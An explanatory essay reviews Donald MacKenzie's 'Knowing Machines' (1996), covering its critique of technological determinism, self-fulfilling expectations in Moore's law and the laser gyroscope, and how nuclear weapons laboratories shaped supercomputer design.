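# Donald MacKenzie's "Knowing Machines" (1996): essays on how technology and knowledge of it are made

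## The book and its approach to technology

*Knowing Machines: Essays on Technical Change* (MIT Press, 1996) is a book of nine essays about why technologies develop as they do and how people come to know what a machine is, does or will do. It belongs to the sociology of technology, which studies how employers, armies, laboratories and customers shape machines. Many sociologists of technology define their work against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society then adapts to it.

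Donald MacKenzie took a degree in applied mathematics at Edinburgh in 1972 and has been a professor of sociology there since 1992, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He has also written books on British statisticians, nuclear missile guidance, computer proof and financial markets.

The introduction opens with three scenes. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passes a Soviet courier a description of the atomic bomb. In 1990 an English businessman prepares to sue the Ministry of Defence over VIPER, a poorly selling microchip whose design has supposedly been proved correct. In 1991 an Iraqi missile kills 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after the radar system guarding them fails to track it. In each case, much depends on what somebody knew or thought they knew about a machine.

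In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) calls the first two essays mainly conceptual and the others empirical. All nine had already been published, over a span of eleven years and for quite different readers, and he edited them only lightly.

| Essay | First published | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Marx and the machine | 1984 | Marx's writings, read alongside modern histories of technology |
| 3. Economic and sociological explanations of technological change | 1992 | Argument about theories, with examples from existing studies |
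| 4. From the luminiferous ether to the Boeing 757 | 1993 | Interviews and documents on an aircraft navigation device |
| 5. Nuclear weapons laboratories and the development of supercomputing | 1991 | Interviews and documents on the laboratories as customers |
| 6. The charismatic engineer (with Boelie Elzen) | 1991 | Interviews and documents on the computer designer Seymour Cray |
| 7. The fangs of the VIPER | 1991 | The record of the dispute over one chip |
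| 8. Negotiating arithmetic, constructing proof | 1993 | Disputes among computer scientists |
| 9. Computer-related accidental death | 1994 | A count of reported deaths |
| 10. Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of nuclear weapons (with Graham Spinardi) | 1995 | Historical sources and interviews with bomb designers |

MacKenzie defines technological determinism most precisely in the oldest essay. He splits it into two claims, both of which a strong determinist must hold. The first is that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The second is that technical change has no social causes of its own.

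Karl Marx has often been read as a technological determinist, largely because he once wrote that the hand mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam mill the industrial capitalist. A more important text is his 1859 preface, in which he wrote that relations between people in production correspond to a stage in the development of the "forces of production". But the preface is determinist only if "forces" means technology alone and those forces develop independently of social relations. Even Stalin counted workers and their skills among the forces. And in the first volume of *Capital*, Marx argues that social relations shaped factory machinery, which then made wage labor durable after workers had strongly resisted it.

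### Five shared ideas

MacKenzie says that few academics now defend technological determinism outright, but that a popular version survives, in which certain machines win simply because they are the best. He responds by asking "best for whom?" A factory owner and a Luddite could want different things from the same machine, so what the owner took for a senseless fear of progress may have been a fair judgment of the worker's own interests. The question also matters among people who share a goal, since the buyers of supercomputers all wanted speed but didn't all mean the same thing by it.

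MacKenzie argues that a machine may be better than its rivals because it succeeded, even where everybody agrees on what makes a machine good. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David call this increasing returns to adoption. As users gain experience with the machine and developers put more research into it, it improves and attracts more users, while its rivals stagnate. The telephone is a simpler case, since it becomes more useful to its owner as more people have one. An early lead, whatever its cause, can therefore become overwhelming.

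If a winning technology became superior only as it developed, a historian can't explain its success by calling it intrinsically superior. This is the case for symmetry, the rule of not explaining a belief's acceptance by its truth, or a technology's success by its intrinsic superiority. A historian who follows the rule can still say that the winner is better now, but must find out how it became better and treat the losers by the same standard. In a note, MacKenzie praises Eric Schatzberg's study of the wooden airplane. Schatzberg argues that metal replaced wood largely because people associated metal with modernity and progress.

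Expectations help shape technology. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that helps to bring about the state of affairs it describes. In a bank run, the classic case, depositors decide, perhaps for no good reason, that a bank is unsound, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, when engineers, investors and buyers expect a design to win, they put their work and money into it, which helps it succeed. MacKenzie reads Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on the most advanced microchips, as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Expectations are only part of the explanation because physical constraints can prevent what people expect. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, but they did not. Some beliefs even undermine themselves, as when confidence in a computer system makes its operators careless.

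The last and most general idea is that knowledge of machines needs its own sociology. MacKenzie uses "knowledge" to mean shared, institutionalized belief, whether or not it is correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, experts argued fiercely about whether the Patriot, the American anti-missile system, had worked. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same events over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and a sociologist can ask how each side reached its conclusion. Some knowledge is never written down. Even a very good cyclist could not describe on paper everything that riding involves. MacKenzie thinks this tacit knowledge, held in people's skill and judgment, matters in the most scientific industries too.

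### From science to machines

Symmetry began as a rule for studying science. Until about 1970, sociologists of science mostly studied scientists' norms, rewards and careers. Those who tried to explain beliefs limited themselves to politics, religion, or science that was already discredited, such as the "Aryan physics" of the Nazis. David Bloor, of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, called this the weak program. In 1973 he proposed a strong program, which would use the same kinds of social cause to explain beliefs whether they were considered true or false.

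Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, illustrate Bloor's rule with X-rays, which physicists accepted, and N-rays, a supposed radiation that they came to reject. Under the rule, a sociologist should give the same sort of explanation for both beliefs, rather than saying that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays exist and in N-rays because of vanity or wishful thinking.

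Pinch and Bijker then proposed to treat machines the same way, drawing on a study of solar physics and another of the bicycle. A machine, like an experimental result, can mean different things to different social groups until some process settles the question. They call this variety of meanings interpretative flexibility. MacKenzie had also moved from studying science to studying technology. In an interview in *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie 2018), he discusses his years as a doctoral student in the early strong program, when he studied how a commitment to eugenics influenced British statisticians. He also recalls a meeting at Twente in the Netherlands that brought historians of technology together with sociologists who had made the same move.

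Symmetry is easier to defend for technology than for physics. Adopting a machine can make it better, so its superiority may itself need a social explanation, whereas believing in N-rays does nothing to make them exist. MacKenzie also takes on the harder case of mathematics in two essays, one on computer arithmetic and one on proof. Karl Mannheim, an earlier sociologist of knowledge, had tended to exclude mathematics, since hardly anyone looks for the social causes of 2 + 2 = 4.

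### Disputes over method

Michel Callon and Bruno Latour think symmetry should go further. In their actor-network theory, people and things alike are actors in the networks that make up a technology. MacKenzie readily accepts part of this. The team behind the laser gyroscope had to win over managers, the military and civil aviation as well as master metal, gas and ceramics. John Law, another writer in this tradition, calls such work heterogeneous engineering. MacKenzie also likes the argument that large societies could not hold together without walls, clothes and writing, so a theory of society that leaves out technology misses much of its subject. But Callon, in a study of shellfish cultivation, wanted to use the same terms, such as "enrolment" and "dissidence", for the fishermen, the scientists and the scallops.

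Harry Collins and Steven Yearley object that somebody then has to say what the scallops did. The analyst normally relies on the accepted scientific account and so sides with the scientists, whereas the older symmetry had left open whether the scientists were right.

MacKenzie answers by separating the world from descriptions of it. Things influence people's beliefs whether or not anybody has described them, and sociologists can accept this. In an example he borrows from Bloor, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier watched the same chemicals burn. Priestley said that the burning object released a substance named phlogiston, while Lavoisier said that it took in oxygen. The fire influenced both men, but it cannot by itself explain either description. MacKenzie therefore agrees with actor-network theory that things have causal effects, but sides with Collins and Yearley on how people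 describe them.

This seems right, though MacKenzie does not always keep to it. In the essay on the laser gyroscope he admits that he treats the test results as facts, as the engineers did. So Collins and Yearley's complaint applies to some of his own pages, though a history that questioned every test would probably be unreadable.

Latour would drop relativism once scientists stop arguing, which MacKenzie thinks is too soon. Nuclear weapons designers told him how much their settled field still rests on judgment, and defense lawyers can cast doubt on routine drug chemistry in court by showing how much it depends on trust. MacKenzie told Schyfter in 2018 that he had never been a "fully signed-on" actor-network theorist.

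The political philosopher Langdon Winner complains instead, in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), that writers of this school show almost no interest in the consequences of technological choices. They explain why one device beat another but don't ask how the winner affected people's communities and daily lives. Winner says symmetrical analysis "soon becomes moral and political indifference".

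MacKenzie replies that symmetry is a rule only for explaining how people came to accept or reject a claim. It does not determine what to think of the machine, and he hopes no reader of the essay on nuclear weapons will think its authors are indifferent to the weapons. He also does not apply the rule everywhere. The essay on accidental deaths tries to count the deaths and find their causes. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* defends the approach on the same ground, and also argues that the approach's concepts have helped to reveal decisions that never reach the agenda.

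MacKenzie's method follows the groups that take part in design and the choices they openly make. Women and manual workers are often excluded from design, so they have no chance to form preferences there, let alone fight for them. MacKenzie concedes this to Winner. His essays deal mostly with white, middle-class men, and he does not claim to have found an adequate way to analyze what gender contributes to their work. A later article, *The Social Construction of Technology*, takes up the wider problem by adding concepts of social structure from organizational sociology and political economy.

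In a 2018 interview with Schyfter, MacKenzie gave a further reason for his restraint. Winner had criticized *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie's 1990 book on missile guidance, for failing to condemn the enterprise. MacKenzie said he had found it morally impossible to do so. Weapons designers risked harsh criminal penalties if they let slip a secret while answering his questions, and "you can't accept someone's hospitality and then denounce them". That is a decent reason, but it is unrelated to symmetry. It also means that relying on interviews, as much of *Knowing Machines* does, limits what MacKenzie feels free to say about the people he interviewed.

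The historian Angus Buchanan makes a different criticism, that sociologists of technology force the past into preconceived categories instead of building a critical narrative, as a historian would. MacKenzie sees no conflict between theory and narrative. He shares Law's suspicion that a story that seems free of theory may just have hidden assumptions. Theory can also lead people to neglected subjects, as the strong program did by making computer arithmetic look worth studying.

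That answers, in principle, the charge that theory distorts history. Whether it does so in a particular case depends on the history. Chapters 4 to 6, the closest to ordinary narrative, suffer from a shortage of documents because companies and governments keep so many secret. Historians have at least recognized the work. MacKenzie's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the Society for the History of Technology's Usher Prize for "Marx and the Machine" in 1986 and a 1992 prize in electrical history for the essay on the weapons laboratories.

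### Reception

Eric Laithwaite, an emeritus professor of engineering at Imperial College, recommended the book in Times Higher Education's *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech* (1996), though he had some sympathy with colleagues who think that sociologists make work for one another. He wrote that the book's sociological messages would fit into a few pages but were fundamental, and he admired the research behind the examples. He criticized the chapter on accidental deaths, which spends eight pages defining its terms, and thought the subject so grey that MacKenzie should have left it alone.

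In *Machines and Us* (1997), a review for *Books & Culture*, the geographer David Livingstone called the case-by-case argument "messy" but found it cumulatively impressive because of that messiness. MacKenzie holds that technological change is contingent, so a tidy scheme would have weakened his case. Livingstone objected, however, that profit cannot fully explain labor-saving machines, since the Shakers invented the washing machine to leave more time for prayer. The example is a fair reason not to turn the Marx essay into a general theory, although MacKenzie does not do so himself and names war as a separate influence on twentieth-century technology. Steven Yearley, Collins's ally against the actor-network theorists, called the essays "enormously impressive" in the *Times Literary Supplement*, as quoted by the bookseller Fishpond.

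Brian Martin, of the University of Wollongong, reviewed the book in 1997. He considered MacKenzie a rare scholar who could combine technical knowledge, long interviews and theory, but not critical enough of market economics. MacKenzie had written that a firm that pursued control at the expense of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it from competition. Martin cited the economist John Kenneth Galbraith to argue that monopolistic firms have this protection. MacKenzie's statement allows for that exception, so the two differ mainly over how common it is.

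Martin's larger criticism is that the approach does not ensure that researchers ask the most important questions. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of weapons experts and apparently nobody from the peace movement. They then described it as conventional wisdom that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, though the peace movement had never accepted this. The supercomputer essay is about how the military influenced computers, but Martin thinks the uses of computers in war matter far more. His criticism is hard to answer using the five ideas, because none of them helps a researcher choose between questions. A historian can be even-handed about how weapons laboratories chose their computers and still say little about the weapons.

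## Moore's law and the laser gyroscope: expectations that help to fulfil themselves

In "Marx and the Machine", MacKenzie stresses that machines arrive late in Marx's history of mechanized production. Capitalism began when merchants turned independent weavers into employees, who kept working at the same kind of loom, often at home. Employers later gathered workers under one roof and split the work into small tasks. This made labor cheaper and easier to supervise, but production still depended on the workers' skill, which they could use to resist. Machines took away much of this power. MacKenzie gives the example of Cyrus McCormick II, who installed molding machines in Chicago in the 1880s that made worse castings than the old method and cost more to run. Within three years the machines had destroyed the molders' union, and McCormick abandoned them. MacKenzie does not generalize from such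 cases. Many people in early nineteenth-century Britain said that strikes drove invention, but he warns that their agreement does not prove it.

### Profit and rules of thumb

In chapter 3 of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie doubts that any firm could choose the production technology that gives it the highest rate of profit, as neoclassical economics assumes firms do. The same doubt applies if an economist replies that McCormick was still maximizing profit, only over a longer period, because a broken union means lower wages. MacKenzie relies on an argument by the economist Sidney Winter. Information costs money, so a firm that wanted to maximize profit should gather only the information worth paying for. But to find out which information that is, it would need more information, which also costs money.

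Herbert Simon's alternative is "satisficing", or settling for a satisfactory result instead of seeking the best one. Firms follow routines and watch a few figures, and they carry on if the figures look good enough. If not, they look for a remedy close to the problem, without comparing every possible course of action. Different departments may have different routines, so a firm's decision can be a compromise between them.

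Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of the neoclassical view. He argued that firms need not try to maximize profit for the view to hold, because those that happen upon the most profitable methods will grow while the others shrink. MacKenzie replies that this would work in an unchanging world, but that when technology is changing quickly, there may be no single best method for competition to select.

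MacKenzie takes his examples of rules of thumb from the computer industry. For many years, American makers of high-performance computers seem to have set their prices at three times manufacturing cost, though he admits that his data are limited. Cray Research, the supercomputer company, set its research budget at 15 percent of revenue. These examples show that managers used simple rules, but not that the rules reduced profits. A rule may well survive because it works nearly as well as a perfect calculation would.

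MacKenzie also uses Simon's idea against the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American machine tools and concluded that capitalists ultimately seek domination and use profit as a means to it. MacKenzie thinks the engineers did care about profit but could not calculate the future costs of a new technology, so they relied on a general distrust of manual workers. In research that Michael Piore published in 1968, one engineer said he would "mechanize anyway" if labor was only slightly cheaper.

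Martin's complaint about market economics refers to this passage. He added that political economists, environmentalists and Gandhians have criticized neoclassical economics far more deeply than Simon's school has, and better deserve the label "alternative economics". MacKenzie's own account gives Martin some support. MacKenzie says military funding arguably protected American machine-tool makers, letting them put control first until Japanese competitors overtook them. That protection lasted long enough to shape a major technology.

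If firms work by rules of thumb, what they count as profit depends on how they keep their books. MacKenzie therefore proposes "ethnoaccountancy", the study of how people do their financial reckoning about technology, whether or not that reckoning is sound. The historian Judith McGaw had already found a good example in early nineteenth-century American papermaking, where the mills' accounts hid the cost of capital and highlighted the cost of labor, which encouraged owners to mechanize.

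### Are technological trajectories natural?

Winter and his colleague Richard Nelson also tried to explain the direction of technical change. Some patterns, such as the mechanization of manual work and the shrinking of electronic components, last for decades, and Nelson and Winter called these natural trajectories. MacKenzie agrees that the patterns exist but objects to the word "natural", because it can mean two things. It can mean that engineers do something as a matter of course, as when they start from yesterday's aircraft and try to fix its faults. It can also mean that nature produces the pattern, as physical forces carry a stone once somebody has thrown it.

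MacKenzie thinks Nelson and Winter lean toward the matter-of-course meaning of "natural". The economist Giovanni Dosi sometimes leans the other way, writing that technical progress on an established path has "a momentum of its own". The abstract of *Economic and Sociological Explanation of Technical Change*, the paper behind the chapter, says flatly that all three economists are wrong to think of trajectories as natural. MacKenzie is fairer to Dosi in the book, where a note quotes another passage in which Dosi gives weight to profit, governments and social conflict.

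MacKenzie sees a trajectory as an institution. Like money, it works only while enough people expect it to keep working. People gain a stake in it, plan around it and expect others to do the same. They can help sustain a trajectory even if they dislike it. Workers feared that mechanization would take their jobs, and some managers disliked the expense, but firms mechanized because they assumed their rivals would. Some people thought more accurate nuclear missiles would make a first strike tempting, but they believed greater accuracy was inevitable and so did not oppose it, which made it easier to achieve.

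The most precise example concerns supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, the industry broadly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years, or double about every eighteen months. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie how he had used such an estimate. He decided that the machine had to be 10 times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. A microchip expert told him that better chips would probably make it about 4 times as fast, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work in parallel. The design had eight processors instead of three because speed does not rise in proportion to the number of processors.

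The expected rate led this designer to attempt a greater increase in speed than faster chips alone would have given him. MacKenzie argues that it also held designers back, because they used it to judge how fast a machine needed to be. A still faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Cray Research cancelled one ambitious project because the machine would probably have been too expensive.

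This is good evidence because it shows that a designer used a numerical expectation in a design, but it is one designer's recollection of one machine. MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the leading American designer, or the designers of the Japanese supercomputers when he wrote the essay. He inferred from other evidence that they reasoned in a similar way.

### Moore's law

MacKenzie had less evidence to work with on Moore's law. He complained that he could find hardly any published research on what caused the pattern among the economic and social studies of information technology. He had found an unpublished 1989 paper by Arie Rip that made essentially the same argument about expectations, but neither of them had a detailed history of chip design to test it on.

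MacKenzie also got the rate wrong. He describes an annual doubling, formulated in 1964, that had held remarkably well since 1959, with the doubling time lengthening at most gradually in recent years. Gordon Moore had extrapolated from five data points to predict 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, but that year he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. MacKenzie's date of 1964 is defensible, since Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* traces the prediction to December 2, 1964. Moore's famous article appeared on April 19, 1965, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

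If the number of components on a chip had kept doubling every year from 65,000 in 1975, it would have reached about 8.5 billion by 1992, when MacKenzie's essay first appeared. The industry took until 2015 to get there. The Computer History Museum's *2015* gives 2,300 transistors for an Intel processor of 1971 and 8 billion for an Nvidia chip of 2015, or almost exactly one doubling every two years.

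Mollick (2006) finds it hard to reconcile this record with the praise for Moore's law as a stable yardstick for the industry. The revision also counts against any strong version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore had predicted annual doubling, and when he saw that chips would not keep up that pace, he changed the prediction.

Much of the later evidence is more favourable to MacKenzie. Some of the best appears in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who opposes the idea. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a "road map" of the research that chipmakers needed to complete, and by when, to stay on the curve. Kelly quotes Moore, who said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone knew that a company that left the curve would fall behind. Moore also recalled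 that once chipmakers realized a new manufacturing process was arriving every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition.

The computer designer Gordon Bell, speaking in *The Folly of Prediction* (1999), traced Moore's law to the three years that a new generation of chips took to develop. He said that it differs from a natural law because it describes the collective behavior of researchers, suppliers, manufacturers and users.

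However, a road map is partly a plan, and a plan can work without much faith in the distant future. Many insiders doubted that progress would last. Bell admitted that in 1972 he had expected chips to improve for six more years and then level off. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law would last ten more years, and predicted the same in 1988. Moore thought it would end when manufacturing reached a scale of 250 nanometers, which the industry passed in 1997. So the belief that mattered was probably just that competitors would make the next step on time, which was all the designer of the ETA10 needed to believe.

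Kelly thinks belief cannot be the main cause. He points out in The Technium that solar panels and batteries did not improve as fast as chips, though investors wanted them to. MacKenzie can accept this, since he makes the same point with his example of the airliners. Chips also had a rare physical advantage. The engineer Carver Mead calculated in the 1960s that smaller components would be better in almost every way at once, so designers faced few trade-offs. Kelly observes that steady exponential progress occurs mostly in technologies that improve by getting smaller.

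His better argument is that some of these curves began before anybody noticed them. Data density on magnetic disks began growing exponentially in 1956, about fifty years before anyone named the trend. But this example is weaker than it looks, because by Kelly's own account one company, IBM, was setting the pace. IBM held growth to about 25 percent a year for 35 years, because it owned the patents and that rate kept its profits comfortable. When smaller competitors began to improve faster, IBM ordered 60 percent a year, and by the late 1990s the rate had passed 100 percent.

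Kelly also cites Ray Kurzweil, who found that the calculations a buyer could get for $1,000 had risen exponentially since 1900, across five kinds of machine. This trend is harder to explain as a self-fulfilling expectation, because there was no road map in 1900. But Kurzweil drew his curve afterwards and could choose which machines to put on it, so the curve is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

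Kelly's and MacKenzie's views are closer than their language suggests. Kelly concedes that money and regulation can change the slope of a curve, and MacKenzie concedes that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. Physics explains why chipmakers could keep shrinking components for so long, and expectations help explain why they did it at such a regular pace, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

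What counts as progress can change too. Moore suggested that when components could shrink no further, manufacturers could make bigger chips. Live Science mentions a chip with 4 trillion transistors that a company unveiled in 2024. It has that many largely because it covers most of a silicon wafer, so its transistor count is little evidence of whether components are still shrinking at the old rate.

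### The laser gyroscope

The history of the laser gyroscope gives a fuller test, because MacKenzie could interview people who had bet on it and against it. A gyroscope senses rotation. Aircraft, missiles and submarines use gyroscopes with accelerometers to work out their position without any outside signal. The older kind depends on a spinning wheel. A laser gyroscope sends two beams of light in opposite directions around a closed path. When the aircraft turns, one beam has slightly farther to go, so the beams' frequencies differ, and the difference gives the rate of turn.

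The principle came from the physicist Georges Sagnac, who reported in 1913 that he had used it to prove the existence of the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. On January 7, 1963, engineers at the American company Sperry first detected rotation with lasers. Sperry had built much of its business on mechanical gyroscopes, and its managers were skeptical. Warren Macek and his team therefore publicized their work at once, even though this was bound to attract competitors. Their managers would find the device harder to dismiss if other companies thought it could work.

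Despite the enthusiasm, development was slow. The prototype could detect a turn of about 20 degrees a minute, but aircraft navigation required an accuracy of about a hundredth of a degree an hour, more than 100,000 times finer. At low rates of turn, the two beams also pulled each other to the same frequency, and the signal disappeared. Joseph Killpatrick, of the rival company Honeywell, solved this by shaking the gyroscope, an awkward solution because the device was famous for having no moving parts. In 1966 his team expected to reach the required accuracy within a year, but they did not reach it until 1974.

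The decisive trials came in 1975. In laboratory tests in February and March, a Honeywell laser system built for missiles had an error of 0.64 nautical miles per hour, better than the one nautical mile per hour required for aircraft. In May, Honeywell submitted a newer system for flight tests at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, and testers judged that it also appeared to beat that standard. But mechanical gyroscopes were just as accurate and reliable, so airlines had little reason to switch on performance alone, and the laser's lower cost was only a forecast.

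Boeing was then designing two airliners, the 757 and the 767. Its engineers liked the laser gyroscope's digital output, quick start and promise of reliability, and the device suited the high-tech image that Boeing wanted for the new planes. But Boeing would not commit to it unless Honeywell built a factory, and Honeywell had no contract to justify one. So engineers from the two companies formed an informal alliance. They prepared together at a Honeywell engineer's house the night before a crucial meeting with Honeywell's top managers. At the meeting, the Boeing engineers told the managers that the laser gyroscope would never fly on their planes unless Honeywell invested in it. The managers agreed to build the factory.

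The next obstacle was the standard box size for navigation equipment, which a committee of airlines, aircraft makers and electronics companies set. The best mechanical systems were considerably smaller than Honeywell's laser system, so a box chosen to fit them would have shut Honeywell out. Honeywell lobbied the members one by one and bought advertisements at airport gates for delegates to see on their way to the deciding meeting in Minneapolis in 1978. The committee chose a box 25 percent larger than the mechanical systems needed.

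Airlines could still have put a mechanical system in the larger box, so Honeywell also kept its price low. It could justify the low price because it expected to sell laser systems for military aircraft, a market that forecasters put at 12,000. The forecast was far too optimistic, or at least premature, and in the mid-1980s the industry believed that Honeywell had still not recovered its investment. But the mistaken expectation had helped the laser gyroscope to win, and by 1990 Honeywell had perhaps 90 percent of the world market for inertial navigation in civil aircraft.

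Honeywell's competitor Kearfott had a promising new mechanical gyroscope, the Virex, but a vice-president heard of Honeywell's success and moved the funds to lasers. Nearly every other large supplier also invested heavily in lasers, and many cut back or stopped their mechanical work. One supporter of the laser told MacKenzie that even if "spinning iron" (the mechanical gyroscope) were better, a company could no longer choose it, because "it doesn't have the technology charisma". Even skeptics inside these firms did not oppose the investment, although they thought the laser's reputation for reliability owed a good deal to newer electronics, careful maintenance and the cooler conditions in the laser system's larger box.

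Only Delco, a division of General Motors, stayed out of laser gyroscopes. It developed a gyroscope that senses rotation through changes in the vibration of a small hemisphere, which rings like a wine glass. Like Macek, Delco's researchers understood that competitors would help keep their own managers interested, but they failed to attract any. When MacKenzie wrote, it was too early to say what would become of their design.

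By the end of the 1980s, laser systems were beginning to look clearly superior in aircraft. Supporters of mechanical gyroscopes said these could still match or beat the laser with the same funding. Nobody could check, because the test would have cost tens of millions of dollars and no company would pay for it. The lack of a test is a difficulty for MacKenzie as well as for those supporters, because if expectations did deprive the mechanical gyroscope of funding, there is no evidence of how much difference the funding would have made.

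Missile guidance offers the closest comparison. In 1984, Honeywell received $60.9 million and Litton $74.8 million to develop laser guidance for a proposed small intercontinental missile, which needed gyroscopes at least a hundred times more accurate than an airliner's. Despite this confidence and money, the laser systems could not reach that accuracy, partly because of a limit set by quantum physics, and the Air Force chose to modify an existing mechanical system instead. This shows that mechanical gyroscopes were not obsolete in general, but not that they would have kept their place in airliners.

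MacKenzie claims only that there was "an element of self-fulfilling prophecy" in the laser's success, and the evidence supports that. The companies had good reasons to take the laser seriously after 1975, so they were not simply following a fashion. But the two technologies had performed roughly equally in trials, and the large gap between them opened only after most of the industry had decided which one would win.

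MacKenzie later applied the idea to finance. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he argued that traders who used a mathematical model to price options helped for a time to make real prices fit the model. Zvolev (2019), in *Contingency of technology and strong program of Donald MacKenzie*, describes finance as MacKenzie's main subject for the previous fifteen years.

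## Nuclear weapons laboratories, Seymour Cray and the supercomputer

The most important customers of the first supercomputer makers were the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. These makers had fewer customers to please than Honeywell, which had to win over Boeing, the airlines and a standards committee. In *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories and the Development of Supercomputing* (1991), which became chapter 5 of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie asks whether the laboratories shaped the computers they bought, and in particular their architecture, the way a computer's parts are organized and connected.

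Between the early 1950s and the mid-1970s, electronic components became about 1,000 times faster, but computers became about 100,000 times faster. Designers gained the other factor of 100 mainly through architecture that let a computer do several things at once.

MacKenzie used technical papers and interviews with about twenty current and former laboratory staff. His figures for the size of the calculations came from interviews at Livermore, according to passages of the original article quoted in University of Aizu's *LA, LLNL, and Supercomputing*. The weapons programs are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check these figures.

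### Two kinds of calculation

A nuclear explosion is too fast and destructive to measure in full, and tests are expensive. The United States carried out about 40 a year in the 1960s and never more than 20 a year after 1971. Designers therefore relied more and more on computer programs. They thought they knew the basic physics fairly well, but nobody could solve the equations on paper.

One kind of program divides the weapon into a grid, or mesh, of small cells. It stores physical quantities for each cell, then moves time forward in small steps and recalculates all of them at each step. MacKenzie shows how quickly the work grows by comparing a program of the early 1960s with one from around 1990:

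| | Early 1960s, two dimensions | Around 1990, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 |
| Quantities stored per cell | 15 | 200 |
| Words of memory | 37,500 | 25 million |
| Floating-point operations per cell, per step | 200 | 20,000 |
| Floating-point operations per step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers stored in scientific notation. A supercomputer of the late 1980s did about a billion of them a second, so it would have needed 2.5 seconds for each time step of the larger program. Doubling the number of divisions from 50 to 100 in each of the three dimensions multiplies the demand for memory and speed by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8.

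The laboratories' demand for speed was partly a choice, though these figures make it look like a physical necessity. Designers liked to start a big program in the evening and have the results in the morning, so when they got a faster computer, they made the model more detailed. Running times therefore hardly changed over the decades.

The other kind of program, called Monte Carlo, uses random numbers to simulate chance events, such as those in a nuclear chain reaction. Its next step often depends on the result it has just obtained. Programmers call an instruction that selects the next step in this way a branch, and up to 30 percent of the instructions in a Monte Carlo program may be branches.

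Branches can slow a pipelined computer, which, like an assembly line, starts on later instructions before it has finished the current one. At a branch it can't be sure which instruction comes next, so it may have to wait or throw away work. A vector computer applies a single instruction to a whole list of numbers. It is very fast once its pipeline is full, but the pipeline takes time to fill, and a branch forces the computer to empty it.

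### From LARC to the STAR-100

Livermore's weapons designers estimated in the 1950s that they needed a hundred times the power of any existing computer. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, and Sidney Fernbach, its head of computing, asked for bids and insisted on transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Remington Rand won with a bid of $2.85 million but spent $19 million. Its Livermore Automatic Research Computer (LARC) met the specifications, but by the time it was ready, it was only about twice as fast as the IBM 7090, an ordinary commercial machine. Livermore bought one LARC and three 7090s.

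IBM turned to Los Alamos for its own attempt, Stretch, and eight of the laboratory's staff worked on the design full time. IBM also wanted to satisfy the codebreakers of the National Security Agency, and the machine ended up with 735 different instructions. Stretch should have run Monte Carlo programs 240 times as fast as the older IBM 704, but it ran them only 11 times as fast because branches in the programs disrupted its pipeline. Livermore tried to cancel its order but failed. Stretch did have enough memory to hold a whole two-dimensional weapons program.

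In 1964 the engineer Daniel Slotnick offered Livermore a much more radical computer. SOLOMON, named partly for the king's thousand wives, would have had 1,024 simple processors performing the same operation at the same time on different data. This suited mesh calculations very well, and Livermore's computer specialists were enthusiastic. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, would not pay to develop a computer, only to lease one once somebody had built it. Slotnick's employer, Westinghouse, did not want to take the risk and disbanded his group.

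MacKenzie thinks the terms of a lease may have been crucial in keeping such machines out of mainstream supercomputing. If he is right, those terms influenced the architecture of supercomputers more than the physics of bombs did.

Control Data won the contract instead with the STAR-100, the first vector computer anyone had proposed. Its designers had no security clearance, so Livermore declassified a fragment of its main weapons program to use as the benchmark. The contract called for five times the speed of Control Data's previous machine, the 7600, and the STAR-100 ran the fragment seven times as fast. But the fragment contained no branches that depended on the data, and Livermore managed to run only 12 of its several hundred weapons programs on the machine. Staff said that it "met our specifications, but not our expectations", and one complained that they had done no physics for seven years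 while they learned to use it.

MacKenzie concludes that the laboratories' "computational needs" were neither simple nor self-evident. Cameron's *Purchasing Power* (2017) gives this some support. When Los Alamos was looking for a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s, computing experts and users argued over what computing at the laboratory was for, though people there later remembered a smooth change of supplier.

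Secrecy had made it hard to design the STAR-100 to suit Livermore's programs. Livermore could have rewritten the programs instead, and to a limited extent it did. But every weapons program contains approximations, and designers had checked the existing ones against nuclear tests. A radically different program would need new approximations, which Livermore's staff thought would need new tests. Since tests were scarce, they preferred to improve old programs, and so they favored computers that could run them without much change.

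### What the laboratories changed

The laboratories' clearest influence was on the meaning of the word "supercomputer". Business users cared little about floating-point speed, and codebreakers mostly wanted to manipulate large volumes of data. Weather forecasters wanted floating-point speed but had less money. MacKenzie thinks that without Los Alamos and Livermore there would still have been a class of very fast computers, but with a much less definite measure of speed. He admits that this is a judgment, since nobody can observe a world without the laboratories.

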